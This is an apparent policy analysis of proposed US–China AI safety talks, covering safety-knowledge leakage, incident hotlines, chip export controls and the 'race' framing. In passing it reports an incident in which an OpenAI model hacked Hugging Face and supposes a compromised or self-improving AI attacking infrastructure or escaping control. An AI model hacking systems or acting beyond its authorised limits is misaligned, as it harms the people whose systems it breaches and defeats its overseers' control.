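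MacCarthy and Schonander think others expect too much of the first talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that places some constraints on both countries' AI, and the industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each president affirmed a policy he already favored. Their dialogue would likewise do little directly, and could influence a government's actions only through what its experts learned.

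The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted more from the September 2026 talks. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), it urged American officials to begin by briefing the Chinese on an incident in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The officials would then ask whether China was open to slowing development in response to genuine security threats. The briefing fits easily within limited exchange, but asking about a slowdown leads toward the kind of negotiation that MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

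Sheehan, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject trading looser chip controls for Chinese promises on safety. Sheehan argues that safety work is difficult and never finished, so a government that took it on as a half-hearted concession would do it badly. Sheehan would have the Americans walk away if a trade is all that Chinese officials want.

### The nuclear locks

Supporters of exchange often cite permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for them with the Soviet Union. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without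 revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

The case is close to what Sheehan has in mind. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to control its weapons, so the United States could share the idea without asking for anything in return. The case shows that a country can sometimes make itself safer by helping its main enemy.

The nuclear precedent does not show that AI safety techniques are as easy to share. Many methods for making a model safer also make it more useful, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon does not make the weapon more powerful. The United States was also less willing to help other countries. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recounts that American policymakers worried about giving the locks to Pakistan, because better control over its weapons might encourage it to keep them closer to readiness. RAND adds that a lack of earlier contact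 between experts hindered sharing with both Pakistan and China, and takes this as a reason to build contacts with Chinese AI experts now. The history supports that advice, though it consists of only a few cases.

RAND has a similar worry about AI. If the Chinese military had somewhat more reliable models, it might use them where it would not have risked the old ones, and they could still fail there.

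### Can safety knowledge leak capability?

Some safety methods are also useful for other purposes. RAND's clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The same method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests or to follow the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. A test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks could help someone train a model to carry them out. Research into how models work internally has led to more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese developers short of advanced chips.

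Bucknall and colleagues assess four kinds of joint research against four risks. The four kinds are verification, protocols (agreed procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared computers and software for safety research), and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

| Research area | Advances AI abilities generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
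|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The researchers conclude that verification and protocols are the safer areas for cooperation, but they do not rule out the other two. Their ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements, and several of them favor dialogue with China, including Singer and staff of the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS.

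The low ratings for verification apply to developing methods together, and even that has risks. Inspectors in a data center might learn about its hardware and weaknesses, and a partner might hide a flaw in the shared system to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Singer, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to exchange testing methods, which could reveal ways to make models perform better. Testers use techniques that draw out a model's full ability. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. Singer's rule against sharing prompting methods for sensitive data would prevent some of this leakage. RAND would go further and mostly avoid technical subjects, concentrating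 on matters such as incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations then in force required in some form.

However, a dialogue that avoided technical subjects and covered only protocols would add the least to either side's safety. Protocols are safe to discuss largely because they contain what everyone already knows. The best topics are probably ones like how to tell whether a test result is reliable, which fall between protocols and the most sensitive technical subjects.

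Another reply to the leakage objection is that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up. Much of the knowledge is already public. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers. Official talks would add little risk if they stayed close to published work.

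The Center for American Progress wants both countries to commit to publishing their latest research on alignment and control. It says the United States might want to share some safety practices even if China did not reciprocate, which might help if Chinese developers built them into the models they release to the public. It sees no lasting competitive advantage in better alignment. That seems too confident, because learning from human feedback, an alignment method, also improves a model's performance.

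### Whether the two sides mean the same thing

Kevin Allison, a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, predicted that the September summit would produce at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026, *AI Safety*). His reasons were that the two sides define "risk" differently and that Beijing cares above all about protecting the Party. The forecast was about right, since American officials announced a dialogue and an incident channel before the two leaders met and the summit itself added little, but differing definitions may not have been the reason.

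Emily Otto, writing in the same collection, replies that both countries have an interest in keeping control of AI. If a self-improving model began carrying out its instructions in a catastrophic way, either government would try frantically to stop it.

There is some documentary evidence of common ground. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents line by line in the original languages. They left out international declarations to capture what each country tells its own people. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on, for example, the need to tell users how a system works.

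The study is less useful for predicting talks in 2026. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and one of the most important American ones, President Biden's executive order on AI, is no longer in force. When they disagreed about how to classify a passage, they settled it by discussion, and they did not measure how consistently they judged passages. More fundamentally, two documents can use similar words for different purposes. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat and a fellow at the research group GovAI, points out that a phrase such as "secure and controllable" may refer to protecting users or to protecting China's technology industry from foreign threats.

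Chinese state television raised the question of definitions before the September talks, asking for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress sees this as an opportunity and wants both sides to start with a narrow definition. But the distinction could also let Beijing dismiss any American concern as competition.

Specific agreements would avoid much of the problem. The two governments do not need a shared idea of safety to agree that a model should not help someone build a biological weapon. An incident channel needs more agreement, because officials must know in advance what counts as an incident. For example, American officials would probably not expect a call about the kind of fake video that worries China's security minister.

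### Channels that failed

The historical record is discouraging, and Kimmel describes several failures. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two countries promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets intended to give their companies an advantage. The agreement was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge "intent". In 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China suspended military, law-enforcement and climate talks. In February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a special crisis line. Wei declined to talk, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

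The 2015 agreement is the least damaging to Sheehan's proposal because it was a promise about conduct, which AI safety in parallel does not require. The 2022 suspensions are more serious because they show that Beijing will stop useful talks over an unrelated dispute. A dispute over Taiwan could end an exchange of testing methods just as quickly. Each country could continue its own precautions without talks, which is one advantage of not making them conditional on what the other side does.

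Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, reply that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular and narrow and both see some use in it. Their example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. China canceled those meetings as well in 2022, so the example supports their argument only in part. The meetings resumed in 2024, and a narrow dialogue may be easier to restart than a broad one.

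The unanswered call of 2023 matters most for the AI incident channel. Pacific Forum (2022) explained that such calls tend to fail because senior Chinese officers may not speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until civilian Party leaders have approved what they will say. The two sides have had a defense line since 2008 but have used it mainly for routine business, and a new line would not speed up the Party's approval. The AI channel might work somewhat better if it runs through a vice-premier, as Prescott says it may, because a vice-premier is closer than a general to the leaders who give approval.

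*A Crisis in Communication* (Kevin Chen, 2023) argues that the two countries need a foundation of trust to solve the problem and should keep the hotline for true emergencies. Supporters of an AI channel focus instead on its design. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed one within weeks of the Geneva talks. Lucy Luo studied whether such a channel was feasible before joining Carnegie as a visiting researcher, according to her Carnegie Endowment profile.

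Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds that the existing lines are too slow and lack technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. The incidents it covers include the theft of a frontier model and an attack by a compromised AI system on infrastructure in several countries. In such an attack, one government would first ask whether the other had ordered it, and the person answering would need to know enough about the model to be believed. It isn't obvious who that would be in Washington, where, according to Asia Society, no agency is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for the diplomacy.

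### What former negotiators expect

Kimmel also asked 13 people with experience of such talks to rate 12 possible topics from 1 to 5, once for the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress and once for how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The other six worked on Track II dialogues or AI safety.

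Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave cooperation a better than even chance on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to close security holes in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly everything. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, AI-enabled chemical, biological and other weapons, biosecurity controls on models, and the danger from non-state actors.

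The poll is too small for the exact order to mean much. If one of the seven officials changed a rating by one point, the group's average would move by 0.14. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and, for the Track II group, referrals. All seven officials were American, so their ratings are not direct evidence of what Beijing would accept. The groups might differ because the officials have more experience of failed talks, or because people who believe in dialogue are more likely to take part in Track II.

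The officials' two favorites are also very different. On nuclear risk, the governments can already build on the Lima statement. Kimmel notes that repairing open-source software would require close cooperation. It would also raise the leakage problem again, because a model that is good at finding security holes is useful to attackers too. Kimmel would start with a working group that shares information at low cost, probably on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and expand its work if that goes well.

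## The case for pressure first, and the dispute over the "race"

Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, and earlier was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. He is more pessimistic about AI talks than most of the former officials Kimmel polled. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington should improve the talks' chances by first using "maximum pressure" to widen its lead, because Beijing has no reason to bargain seriously until that lead grows.

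### McGuire's argument

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both countries, and that reducing such dangers will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling behind the United States and treat safety talks as a way to obtain technology. As evidence, he cites the Chinese delegation's complaints in Geneva about chip controls.

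McGuire also thinks China distrusts arms control itself. Chinese military strategists describe it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they have claimed that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. China also has not been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. According to McGuire, nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing of substance before the crisis, but nine months later the two had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

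McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping the arms-control promises it does make, but he doesn't name one that it broke. The short-lived 2015 agreement on the theft of trade secrets would support him, though it wasn't about weapons. China has also accepted some limits, such as when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 after far fewer tests than the United States had conducted.

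His next objection is that nobody could verify an agreement on AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are much more favorable to cooperation, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* they also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build extremely powerful systems on widely available hardware, at which point even thorough inspections of data centers would not be enough. According to an interview with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby in The Wire China, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School thinks a treaty would first have to define which uses of AI are unacceptable. That would be difficult because civilian and military AI are much harder to tell apart than a power reactor and a warhead.

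These objections are strong against a treaty that limits what each side may build, but much weaker against Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", in which neither government relies on the other's promises.

McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's position. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it keeps its word. Washington could also leave things as they are and wait for an AI disaster as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis. Or it could tighten controls until China is so far behind that it wants limits on American AI for its own protection. McGuire considers only the last option responsible, because the first gambles on China's goodwill and the second on a catastrophe.

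McGuire put China eight months behind the United States and thought that much tighter controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. He estimated that in 2026 China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms. Chinese developers therefore depend on American technology, which they buy, smuggle through third countries or rent in foreign data centers. Chinese chipmakers also use American tools. McGuire wants to block all of this access. He would still hold a dialogue with China if it covered only safety and left out export controls. He thinks it could build relationships for later negotiations but would not change Beijing's mind by itself.

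### Chips for safety

McGuire and the supporters of limited exchange would both hold narrow talks on safety, and both reject chips for safety, a trade in which the United States would loosen export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Sheehan and Singer reject it even though they want talks now. McGuire objects that it would help China catch up in return for a promise that Washington could not check. The two sides disagree mainly about how much talks can achieve before the American lead grows.

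Mallaby, McGuire's colleague at the Council, is more open to the trade. He supported the chip controls in January 2023 but now argues that they have failed, because Chinese developers are only about six months behind. He told The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally, but loosening them as a "sweetener" for a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering". Under the agreement he has in mind, both governments would review models before release and stop companies from publishing the most dangerous ones for anyone to download.

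Mallaby changed his mind partly because of an eight-day book tour of four Chinese cities in 2026. He had about 30 conversations, many with AI researchers and technology companies, and people raised AI safety without his prompting. Friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect the opposite. He does not claim to have surveyed Chinese decision-makers, and his own translator warned him that few in the Communist Party want to do anything but accelerate. His audience had also come for a book about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who worries about safety himself. The trip is good evidence that some influential Chinese people care about AI safety, but much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would make a deal.

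The terms of a trade would also be hard to set. If the controls barely slow China, Beijing has little reason to offer much for their removal, and if they slow it a lot, Washington would be giving up a great deal. China could also quietly break its promise after the United States had delivered chips it could not take back.

Mallaby replies that Washington made nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union without trusting it. One of his examples, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, came after the missile crisis, so it fits McGuire's history equally well. The other, the International Atomic Energy Agency, predates the crisis, so rivals can evidently build an institution without a scare first. However, the agency did not limit either superpower's arsenal.

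### Would a weaker China bargain?

McGuire's plan depends on China accepting limits in response to a widening gap, but his own evidence suggests China might refuse them. If Chinese strategists believe that strong countries use arms control to stay ahead, they have most reason to refuse when China is weakest. In 2020 Beijing turned down an American invitation to join nuclear talks with Russia, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs.

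McGuire answers that China would want to restrain an American capability that frightened it, and would then find even modest limits on American AI attractive. But it is unclear why the United States would accept limits on itself once it was far ahead. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed in 2024 that America negotiate from a commanding lead. His plan assumed that Washington would still make a safety regime a priority, and that China would not attack before the lead became decisive.

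McGuire also expects superior American AI to detect Chinese cheating, which would partly solve the verification problem. Rendall and colleagues likewise think advanced AI might help monitor arms-control agreements. But under McGuire's plan only the United States would have this ability, so China would have to sign an agreement that only its rival could verify.

Events since May show that pressure does not automatically end the talks, as Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened the chip controls. But there is no sign yet that pressure has made Beijing more willing to accept limits on AI. Nobody has tried the full plan either, since the Trump administration had earlier allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

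Pressure may also become less effective over time. Chan (2026) told a House committee that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but pushed China to build a complete chip industry of its own. Domestic companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Chan does not expect individual Chinese chips to match Nvidia's for the foreseeable future, and he would keep the controls on the most advanced ones. But if he is right about the longer term, Washington would have to use its advantage to secure an agreement before China's chip industry eroded that advantage.

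### How large is the lead?

Other estimates of the gap vary. Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by "several months or more", and Mallaby puts the gap at about six months. In June, Edelman told Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, that it could be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom one asks.

These figures are hard to compare with McGuire's eight months, because he didn't explain how he measured the gap. All of them date from the spring and early summer of 2026, so they cannot show whether the lead has since grown as he wants.

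The gap in computing power looks much wider. Chan compared the spending that pays for it. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Spread evenly, Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, or less than 3 percent of the American total. Chan's comparison covers only one Chinese company and four American ones, and McGuire's 2 percent counts only what China produces itself, so neither figure measures all the computing power Chinese developers can use.

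A country can be far behind in computing power and only a few months behind in models because matching a given level of ability takes less and less computing power once somebody has reached it. If the computing power needed fell tenfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would trail by one year, and one with 2 percent by about 20 months. If it fell only threefold each year, the developer with 2 percent would trail by about three and a half years. These rates are illustrative, but they show why cutting China off from foreign chips might lengthen its lag considerably.

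Chinese developers do better than such arithmetic suggests partly because they do not rely on Chinese chips alone. Chan cites smuggling, computing power rented abroad, distillation, and more efficient model designs such as mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each piece of text. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese companies are also making genuine innovations.

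Benchmark scores also measure only what a model can do, while computing power determines how many people or automated agents can use it at once and how many experiments its developer can run. McGuire told Mallaby that the chip shortage would therefore hurt China more as AI needed more computing power. He added that restricting access to the best American models would make distillation harder. Both predictions are plausible, but Chan observed in April that Chinese laboratories were still close behind the best American ones despite the controls.

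### Different goals

A lead matters most if both countries want the same thing and the first to get it gains a lasting advantage. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, as quoted by Lawfare, begins by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance". Some critics of this race framing say that China is pursuing a different goal.

In the interview with Hass, Chan called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially any mental task a person can. Many American companies are trying to build it, while Chinese policymakers mostly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Selina Xu, a technology analyst, pointed out on a 2025 Center for Humane Technology podcast that China's main national AI strategy, the AI Plus plan, does not mention AGI.

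Sheehan added on the same podcast that Beijing was not pooling its scarce chips for a single developer, as a crash program would probably require. He could not rule out a secret project in a bunker in western China. Xu thought such a project would need so many smuggled chips that intelligence agencies would notice.

A supporter of pressure can reply that China concentrates on applications because it lacks the chips to do anything else. Chan himself cites shortages of chips and capital, along with government policy, as reasons. If shortages are the main reason, loosening the controls could start the race that critics say does not exist. The evidence on China's goals has also begun to change. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions exploring paths to general AI, and *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion in November.

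China could also be dangerous to the United States even if it doesn't want AGI. McGuire thinks Chinese cyberattacks and military operations using AI may soon be the largest security threat America faces. Chan, despite his doubts about the race, says it would be bad for the United States if China were first to have a model as good at hacking as Mythos and could try it on American defenses. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries can copy the reasoning of the publicly released models the American military relies on without breaking into military systems. These dangers justify protecting a lead in particular military and cyber abilities, whether or not the two countries are racing to AGI.

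Analysts also disagree about whether a general lead lasts. *The Great AI Game*, from the Vienna research institute oiip, calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that no laboratory stays ahead for long. It cites a group of Chinese models that came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. On this view, the advantage goes to the country that uses AI most widely. The argument is persuasive about recent commercial models, but it would fail if AI began to improve itself so quickly that rivals could not close a lead of a few months. Supporters of pressure worry most about this possibility.

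### Who benefits from the framing

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies have cited competition with China when asking for contracts and lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, under Senate questioning over the misuse of Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

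This history is a good reason to check what companies say about China. It does not show that their warnings are false, since a company can profit from a true warning. The companies' interests also conflict. Anthropic has used competition with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has said that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Funders outside the AI industry also have influence. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also supported research centers that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking.

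### Whether the race makes itself true

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says that the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. He fears that the story could become true, because each government has a reason to cut its own precautions if it expects the other to rush.

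There is evidence of this in the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led Washington to sacrifice safeguards at home. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". The evidence from China is thinner. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the opening of the AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

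*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a different reaction, in which both governments are moving to restrict each other's models and taking more control over the release of their own strongest ones, partly for fear of what the rival could do with them. Rivalry is increasing mistrust, but it is also leading to more review before release. MacCarthy would build on this by requiring every model, including downloadable Chinese ones, to pass safety tests before American platforms could host it. Washington could impose that requirement without Beijing's consent.

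The best defense of the "race" framing is that the pressure to race comes from the technology, so describing it differently would change little. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region", in which both governments know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that many people moving fast does not prove that moving fast is their best strategy. Reassurance is useless if each country does best by racing whatever the other does, but if racing is the best choice only when the other side is racing, credible information about the other's restraint could slow both. Which situation the two countries are in depends largely on how great the danger of losing control is and how long a lead would last.

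When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he worried that China could take the lead if American companies slowed down alone, which he thought would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never shows how a small advantage in models would become military domination, or which abilities China would have to lead in and for how long.

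If Chinese developers kept up their pace during a unilateral American pause, they could close the gap in three to 18 months, based on Edelman's range. They might slow down, since they would have fewer new American models to distill, but Chan's evidence of their own innovations suggests that they would not stop. American companies would keep their much greater computing power during a pause and could use it to catch up afterwards. Amodei wanted more protection than that, which explains the requests on chips and distillation that Beijing objected to.
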